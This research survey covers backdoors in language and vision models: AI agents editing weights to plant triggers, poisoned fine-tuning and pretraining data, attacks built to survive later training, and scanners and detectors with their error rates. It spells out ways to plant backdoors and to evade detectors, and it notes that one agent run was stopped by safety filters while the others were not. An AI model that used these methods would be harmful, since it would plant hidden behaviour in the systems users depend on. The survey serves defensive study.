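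The agent was Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2, working offline on one graphics processor. It inspected the model's weights, designed a pattern to serve as the trigger and edited the weights directly. The researchers did not allow it to train the model or compute gradients. After each attempt, a separate program returned scores for clean and triggered pictures. The trigger could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, too little for a person to see.

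| Model | Task | Agent | Weights changed | Attack success rate | Cost of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 93–98% | $22.52 |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 98–100% | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 98–100% | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 98–100% | $9.80 |
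| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 98–100% | $29.12 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Reading text | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | 100% | about $10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Reading text | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | 78–100% | about $21 |

The largest edit changed only 0.023% of a model's weights, and scores on clean pictures moved by at most two percentage points. The 78% figure comes from a set of scanned receipts, where the trigger often failed on tall, narrow images. When it failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer rather than the true one.

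The agents mostly used neurons that were inactive or nearly inactive on clean pictures, as Lazarus does. For ShieldGemma, Mythos instead changed the part of the model that processes images so that any triggered picture looked like a blank grey one to the rest of the model, which correctly judged blank grey pictures to be safe.

There was also an eighth run, with Mythos on LlavaGuard. Anthropic's safety filters stopped it, but they did not stop any of the others.

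### What planting a backdoor now requires

In Gu and colleagues' 2017 attack, the attacker trained the whole network on poisoned data. Training a backdoor into a very large model can still take a lot of computing. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by the contestant zxsimon, the organisers of a puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street reportedly spent 20,000 GPU hours on backdoors in three models of 671 billion parameters each. Those models are much larger than the ones above, and the organisers wanted the triggers to be hard to find.

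The completed TrojanMaxxing runs on the screening models each took between one hour and two hours 22 minutes. Lazarus needs only a few hundred small adjustments to the edited neurons, not a full training run. Planting a short, fixed response in a model of up to about 30 billion parameters therefore no longer requires large amounts of computation. Neither group tested the largest open models or tried to plant behaviour that requires judgement, such as writing subtly insecure code.

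The evidence on expertise is a little weaker. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running the older Opus 4.5, found the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. Human researchers then spent months turning it into a general method and testing it on several models. Dabholkar and colleagues did no editing themselves, but they built the agent's workspace, scoring program and written instructions. An attacker with similar tools needs little knowledge of how neural networks work, though neither study tested whether a novice could set up those tools.

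The attacker still has to persuade users to download an altered copy of a model, or have permission to change the weights inside a company before it deploys the model.

### Scanning for traces of poisoned training

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that uses three signals to detect language models backdoored through training on poisoned examples.

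Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than the rest of their training data. If the prompt contains only the marker that normally opens the user's turn, the model often continues with one of those examples, including the trigger.

A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable, especially when the attacker has chosen a fixed response.

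The third signal is that triggers are fuzzy. An incomplete or altered trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner samples text from the model in 510 different ways and looks for recurring strings. It scores pieces of those strings by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and output, keeps the ten best candidates and adds each to a set of ordinary prompts. If any candidate changes the responses enough, the scanner flags the model.

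Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models (88%). It missed the other five because it failed to isolate the trigger in the sampled text or did not rank it in the top ten. In the remaining six models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

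The researchers say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim, which is true of the search for candidates but less true of the final step. There, they measured similarity between responses when the planted behaviour was a fixed sentence, and counted security flaws when it was code. A user looking for some other behaviour would have to guess what kind it was in order to choose a suitable measure.

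Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless conditions that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt starts by asking for it, so a search for every hidden condition would produce many false alarms. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something was odd about them but hard to recover the trigger. Two gradient-based search methods never recovered it. Their own method, which also measures how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, recovered it 42% of the time. In the abstract of their workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, they conclude that no technique they tried reliably uncovers backdoors.

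Their benchmark suggests another explanation for fuzzy triggers. Many random tokens made their poisoned models comply with harmful requests, and the models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Crude poisoning may weaken a model's safeguards in general, so some apparent variants of the trigger may be unrelated to the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative words could set off harmful responses in backdoored models. Whichever explanation is right, a user who only wants to reject a bad file can use the signal.

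Triggers based on a topic or situation are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used random sampling without the scanner's other steps, so it casts doubt on the first signal for such triggers but does not measure how the complete scanner would perform.

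Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the situation that triggers a known hidden action. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions, and audits that only queried the models missed this behaviour.

Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and has no version for models that process images. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses of the trigger, which would remove the third signal. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

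Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used poisoned training examples. Lazarus can work without conventional training, so the scanner would probably find little memorised text to start from.

### Looking for edited neurons

Lazarus leaves its own traces. An edited neuron needs unusually large output weights to override what the model would normally write, and those weights point towards a particular token. Zeng and colleagues used such traces to build a detector that needs no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three of its five measurements follow from how the attack works, and the other two came from studying how AI auditors had recognised edited files.

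The experiment used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, with about 70% of each used to fit the detector. On the rest, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 77% to 98%, and the false-alarm rate from about 2% to 26%.

The detection rate may also overstate how well the detector would work against a new attacker. All 114 edited checkpoints are versions of six cases (three models, each with two kinds of trigger), so the detector was almost certainly fitted on checkpoints very similar to every edited one in the test. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested it on other kinds of edit.

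Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that frontier agents can detect. To test this directly, Zeng and colleagues gave AI agents one checkpoint at a time, with no clean copy and no hint of where to look:

| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
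| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. Astra wrongly flagged only one clean model, but it never cleared a model, so a user with a clean checkpoint would almost always get no answer. Opus cleared most of the clean models but also 47 of the 114 edited ones.

An auditing agent did much better on the TrojanMaxxing models. Dabholkar and colleagues let it read the weights but not run the models, and it flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. It noted abrupt outliers in a few layers and output weights that favoured words such as "Safe". However, the experiment covered only five types of model, and the agents that planted the backdoors were told to preserve normal behaviour and keep the trigger faint, but were not told to hide the edit from someone reading the weights.

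Compressing a model can disable a backdoor planted by editing its weights. Dabholkar and colleagues tried storing the edited weights with 4 and 8 bits each. The ShieldGemma backdoor that Opus had planted survived both. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also broke down on clean pictures. The unedited originals still worked at the same precision, so a user who saw the breakdown would have reason to be suspicious. One version of QwenGuard lost its backdoor at 4 bits and otherwise worked normally, so a user can remove a backdoor through compression without learning that it was there.

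### Reading the trigger from a change in weights

A Lazarus edit should stand out when a recipient compares the file with its base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, whereas Lazarus greatly changes a few neurons. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that model hubs check each upload against its declared base. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base also helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

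A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to isolate because the same training also changes everything else. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for tokens on which the weight change acts unusually strongly. Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's in one of the early layers. For each token *t*, Khilar computes a score *s*(*t*) for how strongly Δ*W* acts on the base model's internal representation of *t*.

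The raw scores are almost useless, since any fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the scores for several clean fine-tunes (five are enough) and converts the suspect's score to

*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*)

where μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean models. A token with a high *z* stands out in this fine-tune in particular. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

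Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test cases. On two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, the method succeeded in 12 of 14 cases. When the attacker disguised the unchanged layers by training them on clean data, it succeeded in 10 of 12.

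Two other attackers defeated the method. The first kept the poisoning out of a larger block of layers than the method examines and filled that block with misleading changes, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The backdoor still worked perfectly in all eight models when the filler was random noise, but another version of the attack destroyed it in half of them. The second attacker knew Khilar's score and penalised it during the poisoned training. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength, with no loss of attack success or ordinary accuracy.

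In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, but a different token had the highest score overall. A better way of combining the scores might recover the trigger, but an attacker could then penalise the new combined score too. The attacker can test a model against any published detector before uploading it, while the defender has to choose a detection method without knowing which attack to expect.

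Finding the trigger this way also doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. The attack therefore barely depends on the trace of the trigger in the early layers, and resetting those layers does not repair the model.

### Trying to switch off a backdoor

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. If one vector could suppress backdoors in general, users would not need to find the trigger. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

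The experiments started with a steering direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

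Recognising a backdoor and controlling it may depend on different features of the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made language models switch from English to French or German. Certain internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the output. Removing some other features did suppress the switch. The researchers found these other features by comparing prompts with and without the known trigger, so the result doesn't give a remedy to ordinary users, who wouldn't know the trigger.

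Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a user who relied on such a benchmark might wrongly think steering was harmless.

### Why these successes do not contradict the proofs

Detecting Lazarus or an ordinary poisoned fine-tune shows that those attacks leave traces, but other attacks may leave none. Contradicting one of the proofs would require an efficient test that keeps distinguishing models backdoored by the proof's method from the proof's own clean models as the networks grow.

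Khilar accepts that the proofs also limit trigger recovery. Anyone who recovers a trigger can try it on the model and confirm the backdoor, so a general method of recovery would also be a general method of detection.

Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko about whether attackers who can only supply poisoned data can build the backdoors in the proofs. These attackers rely on training to teach the network to recognise the trigger. If the trigger is too hard for training to learn, they cannot install it, and if training can learn it, a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. If this argument is right, the 14 successes are what we would expect for poisoned fine-tuning.

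Someone who uploads a finished checkpoint has no such restriction, because they can write the weights directly. Lazarus is a practical example of direct editing, with little attempt to hide the result from people who inspect the weights. The constructions in the proofs hide the edit but need conditions that ordinary checkpoints don't meet, such as added noise or obfuscated circuits. None of the experiments above tests a provably hidden edit in an ordinary language model.

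### How many alarms would be true

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the detector. Let *p* be the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of clean checkpoints that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are true is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 contains a Lazarus edit, a rate chosen only for illustration. With the detector's measured rates, the result is

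0.001 × 0.914 / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) = 0.0093

or about 1%. The same calculation for a hub that scans 100,000 checkpoints, 100 of them backdoored, gives these results:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 91 | about 9,700 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | 73 | about 970 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | 56 | about 1,900 | 2.8% |

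Astra does best because it raises few false alarms, but its estimated false-alarm rate comes from a single mistake among 103 clean models. If the actual rate were 5%, which the data do not rule out, only 1.4% of the models it flagged would contain backdoors.

For half the alarms to be true, the Lazarus detector would have to flag no more than about one clean checkpoint in 1,100. A stricter threshold might achieve this, though it would miss more edits. The 31 clean models tested are far too few to tell. To be 95% confident of a rate this low, the researchers would need to test about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but that sample is also far too small to show such a low rate.

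A hub could use Astra as a second test on files flagged by the Lazarus detector. If the two made errors independently, about 41% of the files that both flagged would be backdoored, and together they would catch about two thirds of the edits. Independence is doubtful, however, because both check the same weights for odd patterns, and both could wrongly flag a clean model with naturally large weights.

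An alarm is more likely to be true when the user has a specific reason for suspicion. If the chance of an edit is one in ten before the test, for instance because the file differs from its declared base in a few neurons, about half the alarms are true. A bank that can do without the flagged files will care more about the ones that pass. If a file passes, the chance that it contains a Lazarus edit falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500, provided the attacker did not design the edit to evade the detector.

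## Experiments on fine-tuning before and after the handover

An organisation that adopts a language model often trains it further before use, or has someone else do so. Whoever does this fine-tuning, or supplies data for it, can plant a backdoor. But fine-tuning by an honest recipient may weaken or remove a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

### What each party controls

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a study from Microsoft, described attacks on coding agents through post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant or agent. An attacker can supply either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint, and the finished agent may then run the attacker's code. With a poisoned dataset, the developer still does all the training. Other routes divide control differently:

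| Route | What the attacker controls | What the recipient controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Some of the examples | The base model, the other data and the training |
| Fine-tuning service | The training run and the weights it returns | The base model and usually the data it sends |
| Shared adapter | A small file of added weights | The base model and any later training |
| Poisoned checkpoint | All the weights | Any later training |
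| Poisoned pretraining text | Some of the documents | Everything else |

An attacker may need very little data. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, planted reliable backdoors with as few as 90 poisoned examples. Their trigger is the length of the input. A language model tracks each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length. In one version of the attack, a long input makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. In another, an ordinary conversation grows past the threshold, and the model then calls a tool that leaks private information. The researchers call this second attack a proof of concept and do not claim that it reliably steals data.

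The inputs in the poisoned examples look normal, but the answers may not. In the system-prompt attack, each poisoned answer includes a statement that the system prompt follows. A developer who read through the dataset could spot this statement without knowing the trigger.

In *Poison with Style*, victims also supply the trigger themselves, through the formatting of their code, which editor plugins often apply automatically. Models trained on the poisoned dataset wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when their input used the chosen style, and their normal performance barely changed. Fine-tuning designed to protect models from such attacks did not stop this one.

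A dishonest fine-tuning service has more freedom because it can choose the examples, the loss and the number of steps, and can edit the weights afterwards. In the persistence experiments below, researchers simulated such a service by fine-tuning a public model on triggered examples and handing it over. They did not test a commercial service, so their results concern what such a company could do. The methods for checking outsourced training apply here too, and replaying a short fine-tuning run takes much less computation than a full training run. But the client still needs to know what the run should have contained.

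An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user adds to a base model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, the adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

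An attacker can train an adapter on poisoned examples, and the adapter then adds a backdoor to a base model that the user got from a trustworthy source. As with other backdoors planted by fine-tuning, comparing the adapted model with the base model does not isolate the backdoor.

### How much honest fine-tuning removes

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through the whole process of turning a downloaded model into an agent that fixes software. The attacker fine-tuned three Qwen coding models on 2,345 pairs of examples. In one example of each pair, a code comment with the words "TEST MODE" preceded a command that uploads a file of the user's credentials. The other example had no such comment and ended with the agent's normal response.

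The developer then trained the model honestly in two stages. It first used 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reproduce 5,000 successful work sessions. It then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks itself and received a reward for solving them or coming close.

Before the developer's training, the trigger worked in all 100 test cases. After supervised fine-tuning, it worked in 8 cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 for the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning left these numbers almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8. More supervised fine-tuning on the same data could reduce the success rate further, but it did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model.

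An attack that succeeds 7% of the time can still do a lot of damage. If each encounter with the trigger independently had a 7% chance of causing the upload, an agent that met the trigger ten times would upload the credentials at least once with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. An attacker who puts the comment into a widely used code repository gets many such chances.

In some tests, the success rate rose during reinforcement learning. The largest proportional increase was from 6% to 12%, in the 30-billion-parameter model with the trigger placed as early as possible. There were 100 test cases, so a change of this size could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would recur. Two earlier studies they cite, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and *Malice in Agentland* (2025), also found that backdoors outlasted reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement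 learning fails to remove backdoors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse.

The attack on the 30-billion-parameter model was not very stealthy. The model solved 101 of 300 standard software tasks before the attacker planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, and the developer's training did not restore its performance. A developer who knew the original score would probably reject the model.

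### Why some backdoors fade and others last

Let *L*_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's command a high probability after the trigger. Let *G*_bd be its gradient and *G*_cl the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. One step of honest training with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − η*G*_cl. For a small step, the backdoor loss becomes approximately

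*L*_bd(θ − η*G*_cl) ≈ *L*_bd(θ) − η⟨*G*_bd, *G*_cl⟩

If the product in angle brackets is negative, honest training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, honest training strengthens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the data. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. The signature backdoor provably survives because clean data produce no gradient on the weights that check the signature, which makes the product zero. Direct edits to neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text should have some of the same protection.

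Zhan and colleagues derive two measures from this formula. Strength is *S* = −log *L*_bd, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient:

*C* = ⟨*G*_bd, *G*_cl⟩ / ‖*G*_bd‖

A rough calculation shows how *S* and *C* interact. When this kind of loss is close to zero, its gradient is roughly proportional to the loss itself. Each honest training step then multiplies the loss by a nearly constant factor, so *S* changes by a nearly constant amount. When *C* is negative, its size therefore determines how fast honest training reduces *S*, and a higher starting *S* takes more steps to wear down.

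The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion model had a strength *S* of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, or a probability of about 99.998% for the attacker's command. If each honest step lowered *S* by 0.0035, a figure chosen only for illustration, that probability would fall to about 51% after 3,000 steps. For a backdoor that started at 14.3, it would still be about 98%. Both backdoors would work almost every time at the handover, so even a tester who knew the trigger could not tell from the success rate which would last longer.

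Real training is less regular than this because the gradients change along the way. In the experiment, the success rate rose and fell during supervised fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues tested the two measures by making many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with *C* close to zero, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the rate generally rose with *C*. Each comparison held the other measure only approximately constant, so the results support the explanation but don't fully separate the two causes.

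The gradient argument also helps explain why honest training deactivated a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The attacker poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The developer then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, using clean data on harmless behaviour. This deactivated the backdoor. The clean data taught almost exactly the opposite of what the attacker had taught, so the two gradients probably conflicted. A bank that fine-tunes a model on loan documents has no reason to expect such a conflict.

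### Attackers who prepare for honest training

Zhan and colleagues also designed an attack, PersistBD, that raises both strength and compatibility before the handover. It trains a LoRA adapter on a model that already has a backdoor and merges the adapter into the weights. To raise compatibility, it measures the clean loss after a small imaginary step of size ε in the direction that reinforces the backdoor. If *ĝ* is the backdoor gradient scaled to length 1, then

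*L*_cl(θ − ε*ĝ*) ≈ *L*_cl(θ) − ε*C*

so reducing the left side tends to increase *C*. The attacker does not have the developer's data and estimates the clean gradient from 1,200 similar work sessions. It does have to know what kind of task the developer has in mind and which agent software the developer will use.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD raised *S* from 10.9 to 14.3 and *C* from −0.079 to +0.016. The trigger worked in 74% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor. Without the part of the method that increases strength, the success rate after supervised fine-tuning fell to 5%.

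The stronger backdoor was also easier to detect at first. On release, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the upload command on 5% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. If each step of a trial run carried that chance, a recipient who watched 60 steps would have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. None of the 100 clean test inputs set off the command during or after reinforcement learning, so the best time to catch this attack is before the developer trains the model.

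In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) describe P-Trojan, an attack that optimises the trigger instead. It searches for words that make the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. An ordinary trigger scored 0.20 and the optimised one 0.60. Before fine-tuning, both triggers worked every time. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a dataset for classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, the ordinary trigger worked 70% of the time and the optimised one still worked every time.

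Taken literally, the gradient argument implies that the ordinary backdoor should have grown stronger too, since its similarity of 0.20 is positive. But the argument concerns gradients with respect to the weights, and Cui and colleagues calculate them with respect to the text's representation in the last layer. Their measure seems useful for ranking triggers but does not predict whether a given one will fade. The theory behind the measure is also fairly weak. A theorem in the paper limits the gap between the two losses to a constant times √(2 − 2*c*), where *c* is the similarity, and raising *c* from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers that limit by only 29%. The case for P-Trojan therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

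In a harder test, the user first fine-tuned on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted and then on unrelated tasks. Cui and colleagues report over 99% persistence for P-Trojan, while the effectiveness of earlier attacks dropped by 50% to 70% over several rounds of fine-tuning. Training methods designed to stop a model forgetting earlier skills, such as replaying data from old tasks, also helped preserve the backdoor.

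The table puts the results side by side, with parameter counts in billions (B):

| Attack | Model and task | Honest training after the attack | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor (Zhan and colleagues) | Qwen coding agents, 3B, 7B and 30B | 3,000 supervised updates, 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| PersistBD (Zhan and colleagues) | The same | The same | 22%, 76% and 36% |
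| Ordinary trigger (Cui and colleagues) | Language model, film reviews | Fine-tuning on clean film reviews | 70% |
| P-Trojan (Cui and colleagues) | Language model, film reviews | Fine-tuning on clean film reviews | 100% |
| P-Trojan (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, several tasks | Fine-tuning on the targeted task, then on others | Over 99% persistence |
| Poisoned refusal data (*Sequential Data Poisoning*) | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, up to 8B | DPO on clean preferences | Backdoor deactivated |

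The tasks and definitions of success differ too much across studies to rank the attacks. But in each study that compared attackers who prepared for further training with attackers who did not, those who prepared kept a much higher success rate. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites earlier work in which backdoors in agents remained robust after fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

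A recipient doesn't have the trigger, so it cannot measure how much of a backdoor its own fine-tuning has removed. Fine-tuning may well reduce the risk from a careless attacker, but the recipient has no way of knowing whether its attacker was careless.

### Searching for the trigger

One alternative is to look for the trigger itself. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier detectors often looked for unusual patterns in a pretrained model's outputs. Fine-tuning shifts those outputs, so a pattern recorded beforehand no longer matches, but the trigger words stay the same.

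Patronus searches for words that, when added to a text, move the model's internal representation of it far from its normal position. The representations of different texts with the same trigger also end up close together, while those of texts with different triggers end up far apart. The cosine similarity between texts with and without the trigger words was 0.97 in a clean BERT model and 0.08 in a backdoored one.

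Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and nine tasks, and it detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors. The defender can then filter out inputs that contain the triggers and retrain the model to ignore them. This reduced attack success to the level of clean models.

These results apply to one family of attacks, in which the attacker ties trigger words to fixed points in the model's representation so that the backdoor works for any later task. Patronus also takes its candidate triggers from a list of 7,000 words, so it would not find a trigger based on input length or code formatting.

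### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

Some attackers design backdoors that the user's own training switches on. An early method, Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB), uses meta-learning to optimise the weights for how they will behave after further training. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that FAB works only if the user's task closely resembles the one the model originally learned. They developed an attack on image encoders that still works when the task changes more and the user retrains every layer.

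The attacker collects images similar to those the user is likely to have and fine-tunes several copies of a public encoder on them. The attacker then designs a trigger, a faint pattern that makes these copies choose the attacker's category but has no such effect on the original encoder.

Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and finally hides the backdoor with more training. Let *z*_adv be the model's score for the attacker's category on a triggered image, and *z*_other the highest score for any other category. The hiding stage reduces the penalty

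max(0, 2 + *z*_adv − *z*_other)

If the attacker's category scores 5 and the best alternative scores 4, the penalty is 3, and it falls to zero once the alternative leads by 2 points. By then the trigger no longer works, and the attacker publishes the encoder.

When the user fine-tuned the encoder on clean images, the backdoor came back, and its success rate rose by 57 percentage points on average. Jin and colleagues found that training on the ordinary task and the backdoor together was critical. A plausible reason is that the user's training pushes the weights back towards a state in which the encoder had learned both.

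The attack also worked when the attacker and the user had images from different sources. In one test, the attacker prepared the attack with one collection of aerial and satellite images, and the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on another. The trigger made the model classify 87% of images from other categories as "parking lot", compared with 18% for FAB. In a test on tissue images from a hospital absent from the user's training data, it made the model classify 72% of tumour images as "no tumor". The best earlier method reached 63%, and the margins of error overlap.

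The attacker has to guess the general task and at least one of its categories. This is easy when many people use the encoder to classify tissue samples, but harder when a bank uses it to sort documents into private categories. The experiments also cover only image models.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six either failed after fine-tuning or could not reliably remove the backdoor without making the model much less useful. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor but works only on CLIP models. Most tests that look for a working trigger at download will find nothing, because the trigger does not work until the model is fine-tuned. A recipient should therefore repeat its tests on the fine-tuned model, although the available ones are unreliable.

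### Poisoned text and honest trainers

An organisation could avoid all these suppliers by training a language model from scratch, but it would still need a huge amount of text, probably mostly from the web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested what an attacker could do by adding documents to such text.

Researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the total. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into a command-line agent. The attacker had no access to the models and knew nothing about the later training.

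The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from a particular web address. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the script at any time. One set of poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in made-up conversations. Another presented it as fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that a certain folder now requires the command.

The factual documents worked much better than the conversations: when the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on the largest agent, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief, which the agent can then act on in situations the documents did not cover. The trigger worked equally well with paths that had not appeared in the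 poisoned text. Such paths occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker does not have to insert the trigger.

The table shows success rates for the factual documents after all the clean training:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string of symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

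These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so 92.7% is not the success rate for a single attempt. That rate would be about 8% if every prompt were equally vulnerable, and higher on average if some prompts are more vulnerable than others. The measure is most relevant to an attacker who gets many chances.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general benchmarks, with averages of 58.5% and 58.3% for the largest size. They produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger, and clean models never produced it.

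The success rate was low right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned to respond in the format that agents use. The backdoor began to work once supervised fine-tuning taught them the format. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The DPO data came from the same Anthropic collection that deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. In this experiment, the data had little to do with the attacker's command, which fits the gradient explanation.

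Everyone who trained these models was honest. A developer in this position could run every stage on its own machines, follow the stated procedure exactly and pass a check that replayed all of the training, and its agent would still contain a backdoor. This is a counterexample to the claim that an organisation is safe if it has no malicious trainer. Defenders of that claim could count people who write web pages as parties to the pipeline, but then no developer that trains on web text could be sure that every party was honest.

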